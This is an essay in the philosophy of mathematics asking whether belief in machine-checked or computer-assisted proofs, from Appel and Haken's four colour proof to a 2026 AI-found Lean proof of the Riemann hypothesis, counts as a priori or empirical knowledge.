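# Is trusting a machine-produced proof a priori or empirical knowledge?

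## A priori knowledge, empirical knowledge and the work machines do in proofs

Philosophers have long treated mathematics as the standard example of a priori knowledge, which rests on reasoning rather than observation. A mathematician who proves a theorem takes no measurements and runs no experiments. But since the 1970s computers have done part of the work in some proofs, and by late 2026 there were theorems whose only complete proof was a computer file that nobody had read through. People accept such theorems and seem to know that they are true. Since the computer proof of the four colour theorem in 1976, there has been a dispute about whether people know such theorems by reason or in something like the way they know the temperature from a thermometer.

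Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, was in this position in November 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's AI system Claude, and it came as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program for writing proofs and checking them mechanically. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) records that four machine checks had finished without an error by the next day. On 26 November a check of a rewritten version, cut to about 76,000 lines, ended after five hours with the message "Your solution is okay!" Meanwhile Rubinstein was writing a guide to the argument in ordinary mathematical prose, which ran to 265 pages and still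 relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. So he had strong grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis, but not, or not yet, the grounds of someone who has followed a proof of it from start to finish.

### Warrants, enabling conditions and defeaters

A lucky guess can be true without being knowledge. Philosophers use the word *warrant* for whatever makes a true belief knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, the philosopher Tyler Burge uses the word broadly, to include both reasons that a person has and rights to believe that a person may have without being able to explain them.

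Knowledge is empirical, or a posteriori, when its warrant draws on sense experience, for instance on an observation, an experiment or a track record. It is a priori when its warrant does not.

A priori knowledge can still require some experience, since people have to learn concepts such as "prime number". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* therefore sets aside the experience a person needs to grasp the concepts, and suggests doing the same for the experience that teaches people how to construct proofs. Such experience is an *enabling condition*, meaning something a person needs in order to have the warrant but that is not part of the warrant. For example, a person needs eyesight to read a printed proof, but "my eyes are working" is not a step in the argument. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, contrast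 this with reading a thermometer, where the person goes beyond reasoning and relies on an instrument to learn something about the world.

In *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (1997), David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith offer a test for whether a perception is an enabling condition or part of the warrant, which is to ask whether the person would still be justified after learning that the perception was a hallucination. Someone who grasped the proof of Pythagoras' theorem with the help of a diagram has just as much reason to believe the theorem after learning that there was never any paper on the table, because the reasoning is still good. But if Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner, and Ben then learns that he only imagined her saying so, he no longer has any reason to believe the sign is there.

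Rubinstein looks much more like Ben. If he had dreamt the message on the screen, it would give him no reason to believe anything. The test is aimed at Burge's account of testimony. Burge grants that the two cases differ but denies that perception supplies the warrant in the second. He holds that perceiving the words makes understanding possible, and that the warrant comes from the understanding. So the test counts against calling trust in a computer a priori, but it doesn't settle the question.

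A *defeater* is information that removes a warrant a person would otherwise have. Suppose a student works carefully through a proof and then learns that she had a high fever while she worked, or that most of her recent proofs contained mistakes. She should stop relying on the proof until she has rechecked it, even if every step was correct. Someone who relies on a computer likewise loses a warrant on learning that the machine was faulty.

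On the definition used here, the student's warrant isn't empirical just because an empirical fact could take it away, since the absence of a fever was never among her reasons. (Some philosophers use a stricter definition, on which no experience could defeat an a priori warrant.) But restoring a defeated warrant can change its kind. Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, shows how this happens on Burge's view. Professor X proves a theorem and tells it to someone. Professor Y then says that X is highly unreliable, which defeats the listener's warrant. Later the listener catches Y spreading lies about X. The listener now knows the theorem again, but the knowledge has become empirical, because it depends on having found Y out. Applied to computers, this has a slightly odd result. A person who hears of a fault in a program, and then hears good evidence that the fault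 did no harm, could end up with empirical knowledge of a theorem that a less informed colleague knows a priori.

### Necessity, discovery and certainty

Three other distinctions sit close to this one, and people easily mistake them for it.

Mathematical truths are usually thought to be necessary, meaning they could not have been otherwise, but this doesn't settle how anyone knows them. Saul Kripke made this point in his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity* using Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is presumably either necessarily true or necessarily false, but nobody at the time had a proof or a counterexample, so nobody knew a priori which it was. We likewise learn nothing about Rubinstein's warrant by pointing out that the Riemann hypothesis is a necessary truth.

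Knowledge can be a priori even if the idea first came from experience. According to Albert Casullo's encyclopedia entry *knowledge, a priori*, Kant used the "source" of knowledge to mean the source of the justification, not of the belief. A mathematician might first suspect a theorem because of a pattern in a table of computed values, and then prove it. Although her suspicion had an empirical origin, her knowledge is a priori once she has the proof and believes the theorem because of it.

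Certainty is also a separate matter from whether a belief is a priori or empirical. Kripke observed that a person can read a proof in a book, think it correct, and be mistaken, as people often are. Such a belief may be a priori but rather uncertain. Empirical beliefs can be about as certain as any belief; few people seriously doubt that the sun is hot. The distinction matters here because confidence in machine-checked proofs is now very high. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced "full confidence" in the proof, based largely on the output of various programs. A person can fully share that confidence without knowing whether the knowledge is a priori or empirical.

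### Kripke's computer

Kripke also discussed computers, six years before the four colour proof. He objected to philosophers who infer from the claim that people *can* know some truth a priori that they can't know it in any other way. His counterexample was a machine that reports that a certain number is prime, when no person has done the calculation or found a proof. Kripke held that people who believe the report rely on what they know about "the laws of physics, the construction of the machine, and so on", so their evidence is a posteriori, if anything is. Someone else might still do the calculation and know the same fact a priori.

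A person can learn that 1,000,003 is prime by using a phone or by working it out with a pencil. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The square root of 1,000,003 is just over 1,000, so the person with the pencil only has to divide by each of the 168 primes below 1,000 and find a remainder every time. Both methods lead to the same true belief, but at first sight the warrants for it have little in common. Casullo's entry accordingly lists computer results among the sources that philosophers have taken to justify mathematical beliefs empirically, along with counting objects, reading a textbook and consulting a mathematician.

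Kripke presented this as common sense and hardly argued for it. That was enough for his purpose, since he needed only one case in which somebody knows empirically what somebody could know a priori. It is less convincing as an account of everyone who trusts a computer, because hardly anyone who tests a number on a phone knows how the phone works, let alone the physics behind it. If their belief is empirical, it more likely rests on calculators' track record or on the word of people who understand the machine. Burge later denied that the warrant has to include any such premise, at least for people who understand what their program is doing.

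### Whose knowledge?

Kripke noticed a further problem with the word "can". When philosophers say that one can know something a priori, he asked, possible for whom: God, Martians, or only people with minds like ours? His advice was to ask whether a particular person knows a particular thing a priori. Three questions about a theorem are worth keeping apart here:

- Can anyone know the theorem a priori?
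- Does an a priori proof of the theorem exist?
- Is this person's own warrant for believing the theorem a priori?

Kripke imagined an infinite mind that checks every even number and so finds out whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. That mind would have its answer even if there were no proof for a finite mind to find. A proof can also exist while it remains unclear whether a human being can follow it. A reader who gave ten seconds to each of Alpöge's 17 million lines, eight hours a day and every day of the year, would need about sixteen years. Whether a person "can" do this depends on what we are using the word for.

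The dispute over machine-produced proofs is about the third question. Someone who thinks that Rubinstein's knowledge is empirical can agree that an a priori proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists and that a very patient being could know the theorem by reading it. The second question also gives little support to the view that his knowledge is a priori, because people know that this proof exists and is correct largely from the output of the checking programs. Duede and Davey accordingly ask whether a person can gain a priori knowledge of a mathematical fact purely from a computer's output. Anyone who holds that a person gains such knowledge only after going through the proof is answering no.

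### Informal and formal proofs

The word "proof" itself covers two rather different things. An informal proof is what mathematicians publish: an argument in ordinary language and symbols that leaves many steps to the reader. A formal proof is written in a fixed logical language, with every step licensed by a stated rule, so that a program can check it. Here is a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, first informally and then with the steps filled in, taking 2, 3 and 4 to be defined as 1 + 1, 2 + 1 and 3 + 1:

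- 2 + 2 = 2 + 1 + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4.
- 2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) (definition of 2) = (2 + 1) + 1 (rule for moving brackets) = 3 + 1 (definition of 3) = 4 (definition of 4).

The first line goes back to Leibniz. In 1884 the logician Gottlob Frege pointed out a gap in it. By leaving out the brackets, Leibniz had used the rule that a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c without stating it. Readers aren't misled, because they supply the rule without noticing. A checking program won't supply it unprompted, so the formal version has to contain either the rule or an instruction from which the software can construct the missing step.

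People write formal proofs in programs called proof assistants. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. Taylor uses it mainly because so much mathematics is already available in Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and checked theorems. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been working on his own formal proof, wrote in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that the model's proof follows an exposition that three mathematicians wrote for human readers in 1995. Filling in the steps can make a proof enormous. The Lean version runs to 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to process it.

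### Four kinds of machine work

Computers enter proofs in at least four ways, and they leave the person who accepts the theorem relying on different things.

The oldest use of machines in proofs is calculation inside a human proof. Mathematicians reduce a theorem to a large but finite number of cases, and a program works through them. Duede and Davey count 1,834 cases in the four colour proof. People can read the reduction and the program, but they can't redo the calculation by hand in any reasonable time, so they take its result from the machine.

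A program can also search for a proof, and once it finds one, people can often ignore how it searched. For example, a program asked for a divisor of 1,000,001 may return 101. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying 101 by 9,901, so it doesn't matter how the program found the answer, even if it was a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands. But this only works when a person can check the result, and a proof of 17 million lines is much harder to check than a single multiplication.

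The third kind of work is checking a formal proof. Every Lean proof has to pass through the kernel, which Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche* as a small trusted component. Someone who relies on a kernel doesn't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof, but the kernel must be correct, and the formal statement at the top of the file must mean what they think it means.

AI systems now also write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally". In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which around 45% came with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reported that three of the papers without Lean code had been withdrawn by 12 November because of a sign error. A mathematician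 who works through such a paper and follows it to the end has the same kind of warrant as she would from reading a colleague's proof. If she reads only the abstract, and believes the theorem because the system is usually right, she is relying on a track record.

Machines can do several kinds of work on a single theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, Claude searched for the proof, Lean's kernel and other programs checked it, and Claude and two other AI systems helped Rubinstein write his guide. His belief that the theorem is true has to rest mainly on the checking, since nobody can derive the Riemann hypothesis from a guide that leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved.

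## The four colour theorem and the argument that its proof is empirical

The first computer proof that philosophers argued about at length was a human proof that included a computer calculation. In July 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, announced that they had proved the four colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. (Countries that touch only at a point may share a colour.) Francis Guthrie had conjectured this in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Much of the proof is ordinary mathematics, so anyone who thinks that people know the theorem only empirically has to say which part of the proof makes that knowledge empirical.

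### A smallest map that needs five colours

Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. If some maps needed five colours, we could pick one with as few countries as possible, and four colours would be enough for every map with fewer countries. Appel and Haken drew up a finite list of small clusters of countries and showed that this smallest counterexample must contain at least one of these clusters. They also showed that it can't contain any of them, so no map needs five colours.

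The strategy goes back to Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a mistaken proof in 1879, and is explained in Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016). It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner. If the region outside the map counts as a country, and each country with k borders is given the number 6 − k, then Euler's formula (countries + corners = borders + 2) implies that these numbers add up to 12. Countries with six or more borders contribute zero or less, so at least one country must have five or fewer. Every map therefore contains a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. Mathematicians call this list of four cases *unavoidable* because every map contains at least one of them.

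Now suppose the smallest counterexample contains a country T with just three neighbours, A, B and C. If we erase the border between T and A, T becomes part of A. The new map has one country fewer, so four colours are enough for it. We colour it and then put the border back. A, B and C use at most three colours, which leaves at least one for T. The whole map then uses only four colours, which contradicts our assumption that it needed five. So no smallest counterexample contains a country with three neighbours. Mathematicians call such a country *reducible*.

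A country with four neighbours is harder to colour, because the neighbours may use all four colours. Say they are red, blue, green and yellow, going round in order. Start at the red neighbour and trace every red or green country that connects to it through other red and green countries. If this chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swap red and green all along it. The red neighbour turns green, and red is free for the country in the middle. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow along the blue neighbour's chain frees blue.

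Kempe thought he could deal with five neighbours by making two such swaps at once. Eleven years later Percy Heawood pointed out that the two swaps can interfere with each other.

### What the computer checked

Later mathematicians replaced the five-neighbour case with larger clusters of countries, called *configurations*. Paul Wernicke showed in 1904 that a map with no country of two, three or four neighbours must contain either two adjacent pentagons (countries with five borders) or a pentagon next to a hexagon. A short proof uses discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch invented later. It assigns each country with k borders a charge of 6 − k, for a total of 12, and supposes that the map contains neither of Wernicke's configurations. Every neighbour of a pentagon then has at least seven borders. Each pentagon starts with a charge of 1 and gives a fifth of it to each neighbour. The pentagons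 end up at zero, and the hexagons stay at zero. A country with seven borders starts at −1, so it would need six pentagons around it to become positive, and two of those would have to touch. Countries with eight or more borders can't receive enough charge to become positive. So no country has a positive charge, which is impossible because the total is still 12.

The remaining step is to show that the configurations on such a list are reducible. In 1913 George Birkhoff did this for a diamond of four pentagons. Six countries form a ring around the diamond, and the ring can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these colourings extend to the diamond directly, and the other fifteen do so after swaps of the kind Kempe used. A person can work through 31 colourings, but the number grows quickly with the size of the ring. For a ring of fourteen countries, the largest that Appel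 and Haken needed, it is 199,291.

Appel and Haken built the final version of their unavoidable list by hand, with 487 discharging rules, and Haken's daughter Dorothea helped them check it. Computer programs by Appel and the graduate student John Koch then tested the configurations for reducibility. According to Wilson, the project took about 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working a 40-hour week would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations.

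The computer tested configurations, which are fragments of maps, by running through the colourings of the ring surrounding each one. Each test therefore covers every map in which the fragment occurs. Popular accounts sometimes describe the computer as colouring maps instead (the website Maths Careers says 1,482 of them), but colouring any number of maps one by one would prove nothing about the infinitely many others. Wilson gives 1,936 configurations for the preprint and 1,482 for the published paper of 1977, from which Appel and Haken had removed repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones. They later reduced the number to 1,405. The figure of 1,834 that Duede and Davey use also appears in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026), which correctly describes it as a number of configurations.

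### The proof of 1997

Many mathematicians disliked the proof, for different reasons. Appel recalled an early talk at Berkeley where the audience split by age. People over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were. The younger group had some reason for doubt, since Appel's daughter Laurel found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors, when she went through those pages before the announcement.

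Four mathematicians who set out to settle their own doubts in 1993 sided with the young. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997), in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, call the use of a computer possibly "a necessary evil". They found it more disturbing that the part for human readers was so complicated that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it. They tried to read the proof, soon gave up, and spent a year making their own along the same lines. It needs only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. The reducibility half still requires a computer. A person can check the unavoidability half in a few months, or a computer can do it in a few minutes. (In 2004 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of this proof, which a proof assistant checked.)

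The simpler proof lets the reader leave more of the work to machines, and the people who wrote it trusted it more. This is awkward for anyone who thinks a proof becomes doubtful once a computer is involved. But their greater confidence doesn't make their knowledge of the theorem a priori.

### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko published *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* in 1979. Nearly everyone who has since written about computers and mathematical knowledge has had to answer it. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, and Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, both reconstruct the argument. It comes to roughly this:

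1. Proofs, as mathematicians have always understood them, are convincing, surveyable and formalisable.
2. Nobody can survey the proof of the four colour theorem.
3. So people's belief in the theorem depends on the premise that the machine and its programs gave true outputs.
4. That premise is empirical.
5. So people know the theorem only empirically.

A proof is *surveyable* if a mathematician can read it through and check it as a whole, even if this takes months. It is *formalisable* if somebody could in principle turn it into a formal proof. Tymoczko thought the four colour proof was the first to be convincing and formalisable but not surveyable.

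Appel disputed premise 2. He wrote in 1984 that the proof could be put into a form that one mathematician could check by hand in a lifetime. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate of five years for a single difficult configuration, unless he had a very different presentation in mind. He also called the computer part "easily replicable", because it uses a few simple algorithms that a doubtful reader could program and run. That seems right, but a reader who runs her own program still hasn't surveyed the calculation.

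The claim in premise 3 is the *reliability premise*. Tymoczko argued that we cannot avoid it by saying that a formal proof of the theorem exists and the computer merely traced its steps, because the computer run is our reason to think such a proof exists. No mathematician has seen a proof of the theorem, he wrote, "nor has any seen a proof that it has a proof."

To support premise 4, Tymoczko distinguished the reliability of the machine, for which we depend on engineers and physicists, from that of the program, for which we depend on programmers. Appel's remarks suggest adding the reliability of the data. He thought any remaining doubt would probably be about whether both author and checker had misread some of the input.

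The parts are not equally empirical. A person can sometimes determine whether an algorithm does what its author says by reading it and reasoning about it, because that is a mathematical question. Whether a particular IBM computer carried out the algorithm correctly in the spring of 1976 is a question about a physical object. Premise 4 is therefore most secure when applied to the machine, and the argument needs only one part to be empirical.

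Tymoczko allowed that we may know a priori that the theorem is true if all the configurations are reducible. He considered only the claim that they are all reducible to be empirical. But knowledge of a conclusion is itself empirical if it rests on a premise known empirically, at least for someone who has no other way of knowing the conclusion.

In practice, people come to believe the theorem less directly than premise 3 suggests. In *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, the writer tends to believe that Appel and Haken were right but has no first-hand knowledge of it. He knows Appel's son, who had told him about helping with the programming. Tymoczko can accommodate such cases, because someone further back in the chain of testimony still has to rely on the machine.

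Much of the dispute has been about his second conclusion, that if we accept the four colour theorem as a theorem, we have to change our concept of proof and admit experiments into mathematics. This doesn't follow from the conclusion that people know the theorem empirically. Someone who believes the Pythagorean theorem only because a textbook states it may well know it only empirically, and nobody thinks the concept of proof has to change as a result.

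### Simon says

Tymoczko illustrated the reliability premise with a story about Simon, a genius among the mathematicians on Mars. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, and others that his colleagues cannot prove. After a while he begins to justify steps by saying that the proof is too long to write down but that he has verified it. The others can only sometimes reconstruct what he did, but his reputation is so high that they accept his word and build on his results. "Simon says" becomes an accepted justification in Martian proofs.

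Most readers feel that the Martians stop giving proofs once Simon takes over. Tymoczko challenges them to say why "the computer says" is any better. He thought that if it is better, this is because we have evidence that computers are reliable, and that evidence can't be a surveyable proof of the result in question.

Womack replies that we know how computers work but have no idea how Simon works. Bondecka-Krzykowska (2004), in *The four-color theorem and its consequences for the philosophy of mathematics*, adds that nobody accepts a computer's results on authority. We can read the program, run it on several machines, or write a different program for the same problem and compare the answers. In 1976, for example, the referees of Appel and Haken's paper used an independent program to check the reducibility results.

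These are good reasons to trust a computer more than Simon, but most of them are also empirical. If the Martians found a second genius, who had never met Simon, and she verified the same results, they would be right to become more confident. However, they would only have more evidence of the kind they already had. The same is true of running a program on another machine. Reading the program is different, because the reader comes to understand why the procedure would give the right answer if carried out. Nobody can do that with Simon, so the analogy fails there. But the reader still has to believe that the machine carried out the program correctly.

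Tymoczko tests how far this belief goes with another example, in which a supercomputer reports a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, by a derivation too complicated for anyone to follow. Mathematicians would presumably blame the computer, at least at first, rather than give up arithmetic. Tymoczko takes this to show that faith in computers rests on evidence, which may be strong enough for the four colour theorem but too weak for a more shocking result. However, a human mathematician who announced the same contradiction would meet the same disbelief, so the example doesn't by itself show anything special about machines.

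### What surveying is for

Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in the same journal in 1980. He rejected the idea in premise 1 that being surveyable is part of what makes something a proof. On his view, we want proofs to be surveyable because surveying them is how we check that they are correct. An argument that nobody can survey may still be a proof in the old sense, even if we can't tell. Teller compared it to a good mathematician's proof that is too hard for Teller to follow. His failure to follow it doesn't make it a proof in a new sense of the word.

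This seems right, and it refutes the claim that the concept of proof has to change. It does much less to refute the claim that people know the theorem empirically. Even if Appel and Haken's argument is a proof in the old sense, a person who accepts the theorem still needs some reason to think that the calculation came out as they said, and on Tymoczko's view that reason is the reliability of the computer. The argument for the empirical conclusion therefore does not need premise 1. It can begin at premise 2, since it requires only that nobody has gone through the calculation.

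Teller also argued against premise 2. He said that mathematicians have always used aids to survey their proofs, such as pencil and paper, slide rules and tables of logarithms. The computer is another such aid, and using it is "not a change in our concept of proof". On this view, Appel and Haken did survey the proof, with a machine's help. Womack thinks this is a good point and complains that Tymoczko never explained why paper is acceptable and computers aren't.

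A mathematician who writes out a long multiplication uses the paper to keep track of steps that she takes herself. A computer or a printed table of logarithms gives her the results of steps she hasn't taken, so the computer is plausibly more like the table than the paper. If someone who looks up a logarithm is relying on whoever computed and printed it, then the four colour proof does rest on an empirical premise, though it was not the first proof to do so.

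### Swart's intermediate category

Edward Swart had more at stake than the philosophers because he had been working on his own proof of the four colour theorem. When Appel and Haken announced theirs, he and Frank Allaire had just submitted a paper on reducible configurations. Swart thought highly of computers for this kind of work. "Computers do not get tired," he said, whereas people do, and their attention wanders.

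Swart (1980) argued that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however we arrive at them. He described a proof by cases as showing that the theorem is true if every case in some set has a certain property, listing the cases, and confirming that each one has the property. The number of cases ranges from so few that we can test them in our heads to so many that we need a computer. Calude (2001), in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, reports that Swart graded theorems by whether proving them takes only thought, pen and paper, pen and paper with a great deal of time and effort, or a computer.

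It would be strange if a truth changed from a priori to empirical somewhere along this scale. Bondecka-Krzykowska makes the same objection about prime numbers, since we can test small ones in our heads but need a machine for large ones. The objection works only against someone who classifies truths themselves as a priori or empirical. Tymoczko sometimes does this, as when he calls the theorem itself an a posteriori truth, and there Swart's objection is fair. But it doesn't bear on how a particular person knows the theorem. Swart can therefore accept premises 2, 3 and 4 and still reject the conclusion, because he uses "a priori" for something other than a person's warrant.

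He also proposed a category between conjecture and theorem. Calude describes it as being for statements that mathematicians have verified as well as they can but that lack the full authority of theorems. This is a sensible way to record how much checking a result has had, but it concerns certainty, and the description doesn't mention computers. A long hand proof that only two people had read might belong there too, and a computer result could presumably leave the category after enough independent runs. That result could then count as a theorem without anyone's knowledge of it becoming less empirical.

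### Proofs and experiments

Some philosophers have thought the whole dispute rests on a confusion Ludwig Wittgenstein had warned against. "Calculation is not an experiment," he wrote in the *Tractatus*, and he returned to the contrast for the rest of his life. Secco and Pereira trace its use in the debate about the four colour theorem, including a list of differences that Shelley Stillwell drew up in 1992. The most relevant here is that an experiment can be repeated with a different result, but the result of a proof is part of the proof, so someone who gets a different result has not repeated it.

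In September 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, found a horseshoe-shaped configuration and showed that the four colour theorem would follow if this configuration were reducible in a certain way. Heesch recognised it as one on his list of reducible configurations. Rumours of a proof began to spread, but Shimamoto cautiously asked for another check, and after 26 hours the computer gave the opposite answer. One of the two results had to be a mistake, and nobody concluded instead that the horseshoe had stopped being reducible or was reducible only some of the time.

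Stuart Shanker applied the contrast to Appel and Haken in 1987 and reached a more drastic conclusion than Tymoczko. He agreed that a proof must be surveyable and that nobody can survey this one. So, he argued, there is no proof and no four colour *theorem*, only an empirical solution to a problem about maps. On this view, Tymoczko was wrong to keep calling the result a theorem after admitting that the argument relied on an experiment. Shanker thought a proof should let the reader see the rule that connects its steps, and that Appel and Haken had only described what their computer did.

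The argument that the proof is empirical is difficult to accept. Birkhoff's treatment of the diamond, with its 31 colourings, is a proof by anybody's standards, and the computer applied the same sort of procedure to larger rings. If only the larger cases are experiments, the difference must come from the number of colourings, and it isn't clear why having more of them would turn a proof into an experiment.

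Secco and Pereira, who are sympathetic to Wittgenstein, think Shanker was wrong about the descriptions, because a description of a program also serves as a rule for carrying out the calculation. They borrow a distinction between *local* surveyability, the ability to check each step, and *global* surveyability, the ability to grasp why steps of that kind are enough to prove the theorem. For human beings, the four colour proof is globally surveyable, but parts of it are not locally surveyable. So they accept premise 2 only in the local sense. They also deny that running the programs was anything like a scientific experiment, since the machine was doing a calculation that a person with enough time and patience could do.

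They are probably right about that, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. Somebody who understands the rules of long multiplication, and why they work, doesn't know what 7,919 times 6,841 is until she applies the rules or gets the answer from somebody or something that has. Similarly, a reader who has global surveyability knows that the theorem is true if the calculation comes out as Appel and Haken reported, and Tymoczko never denied that. In the case of the horseshoe, everyone involved understood that the question had just one right answer, and they still had to decide which result to trust.

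Stillwell comes close to allowing for this. She reads Wittgenstein as seeing a proof in two ways, as a standard for what counts as correct and as an event, in which somebody or something carries out the steps at a particular time. The contrast between proofs and experiments applies to proof as a standard, whereas the reliability premise is about the event.

In 2008 the logician Dag Prawitz defended what is probably the most durable version of Tymoczko's view. He agreed that if people have established a theorem only by relying on computers, "the theorem is known only a posteriori". But he saw no reason to infer that it is less certain, and thought that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a human being's. This version doesn't need premise 1, so it avoids Teller's main objection, and it treats computer runs as calculations, as Secco and Pereira want. It still depends on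 the claim that the machine's reliability is part of people's warrant for the theorem, which Burge denies. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, who replied to Tymoczko in the same year as Teller, accepted that the proof relies on an empirical premise and said that calculations by hand do too.

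## Whether long proofs by hand are empirical too

Detlefsen and Luker argued in 1980 that trusting a person's calculation requires the same beliefs as trusting a computer's. According to this parity argument, if those beliefs make a computer proof empirical, then much of ordinary mathematics has always been empirical too.

### Adding the numbers from 1 to 100

They took their example from Tymoczko, who had used it to show what an a priori proof looks like. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one writes 1 to 50 in a row and 100 down to 51 underneath, so that the columns are 1 and 100, 2 and 99, and so on. Each of the fifty columns adds up to 101, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050. The method goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss, and Tymoczko held that such a proof contains everything a reader needs to be convinced.

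Detlefsen and Luker replied that the reader also has to be sure of several other things, which Womack lists:

- The method is mathematically sound.
- The program is a correct version of the method.
- Whoever or whatever does the calculating follows the program correctly.
- The reported result is the one the calculation produced.

When a pupil calculates by hand, the steps she tells herself to follow serve as the "program." She has to multiply 50 by 101 correctly and then write down 5,050, not 5,500. Whether she made a mistake depends on what happened on a particular occasion, and Tymoczko counted beliefs about such events as empirical when a computer did the work.

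Detlefsen and Luker rejected the obvious reply that a person calculates in tiny steps and sees each one to be true. They argued that the rules of long multiplication are useful because they require no insight, and that a person who follows them works on marks on paper rather than on the numbers the marks stand for. Calculation is therefore a physical activity, and its success depends on physical facts.

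Gauss's sum is a poor example of this. A reader can see why all the columns agree, since each move to the right adds one to the top number and takes one from the bottom number. The argument is stronger for a page of long multiplication, and Christensen and Kornblith's hallucination test shows the difference. If the pupil learns that she hallucinated the paper, she still has Gauss's argument. But if she had used the imaginary sheet to multiply two ten-digit numbers, reading back digits she no longer remembered writing, she would have no reason to think the digits had stayed the same, and she should start again.

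Frege would have disagreed. He made fun of the logician Ernst Schröder for laying down an "Axiom of Symbolic Stability", which guarantees that symbols stay the same in our memory, or preferably on paper, while we reason. Frege complained that mathematicians were confusing the grounds of a proof with the conditions for carrying it out. On his view, stable ink is only a condition for carrying out the proof. That seems right when the paper only helps a person keep her place, but less clearly so when it supplies a digit she has forgotten.

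### Descartes on memory, Hume on accounts

A person who works without paper still relies on memory. In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, written in the 1620s, Descartes compared a long deduction to a chain whose links nobody can see all at once. We know that the last link connects to the first because we went along the chain and remember that each link joined the next, so deduction gets "its certainty from memory".

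Rules VII and XI offer a remedy. Suppose someone has worked out how A relates to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E. She doesn't yet see how A relates to E. Descartes advises her to run through the series again and again, faster each time, until she leaves hardly anything to memory and seems to see the whole at once. This might work for four relations, but it is hopeless for the 700 pages of hand calculation in the four colour proof. Still, Descartes treated reliance on memory as a weakness to overcome, and didn't conclude that deduction was a kind of observation. (Burge later argued that memory in a proof preserves earlier results without adding a premise about the past.)

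A century later, Hume gave a very different account of rechecking in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He observed that no mathematician fully trusts a new proof. The mathematician's confidence rises with each rereading, rises further when friends approve, and is greatest when the learned world applauds. Hume thought this rise in confidence could only be an accumulation of probabilities, based on past experience of when reasoning succeeds and when it fails.

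Hume's other example was bookkeeping. Merchants rely on the structure of the accounts as well as the skill of their accountant. This structure is presumably double-entry bookkeeping, in which two sets of figures must agree. The result of a long addition is therefore only probable. If we shorten the addition one number at a time until only two numbers remain, probability doesn't turn into knowledge at any step. Hume concluded that "all knowledge degenerates into probability," including our knowledge of the shortest sum.

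The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show this, just as the lack of an exact minute when evening becomes night doesn't show that it is always night. But Hume also argued that if every single addition were certain, the whole sum would be certain too, since it consists of nothing else. So if we doubt the long sum, we must doubt the short ones at least a little.

### How small errors add up

A very small doubt about each step is enough. Suppose a mathematician gets one step in 10,000 wrong, and that her mistakes are independent of one another. A proof of 10,000 steps is free of mistakes only if she gets every step right, and the probability of that is

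(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

So the proof has about a 63% chance of containing an error, even though she is 99.99% reliable at each step. If she rechecks it and catches nine errors in ten, the rate of surviving errors falls to one in 100,000 steps, and the chance that at least one survives falls to about 10%. Another equally good check would lower that chance to about 1%.

In practice the next check will probably be less effective, because the mistakes she missed are the kind she tends to miss. Other readers help, but they can share her blind spots. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) mentions another false proof of the four colour theorem, which Peter Guthrie Tait published in 1880. Like Kempe's, it stood for eleven years.

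A person whose proof has a 63% chance of being wrong doesn't know the theorem, a priori or otherwise. After enough checking she may know it. Her knowledge then depends on how often she makes mistakes, but that doesn't make it empirical, for the same reason as with the student's fever. She believes the theorem because of the steps of the proof, and her error rate is not one of them. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell draw a similar distinction in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*. They count a calculator's printout or a colleague's word as evidence for a theorem, but they think that carrying out a proof supports belief in some way other than as evidence.

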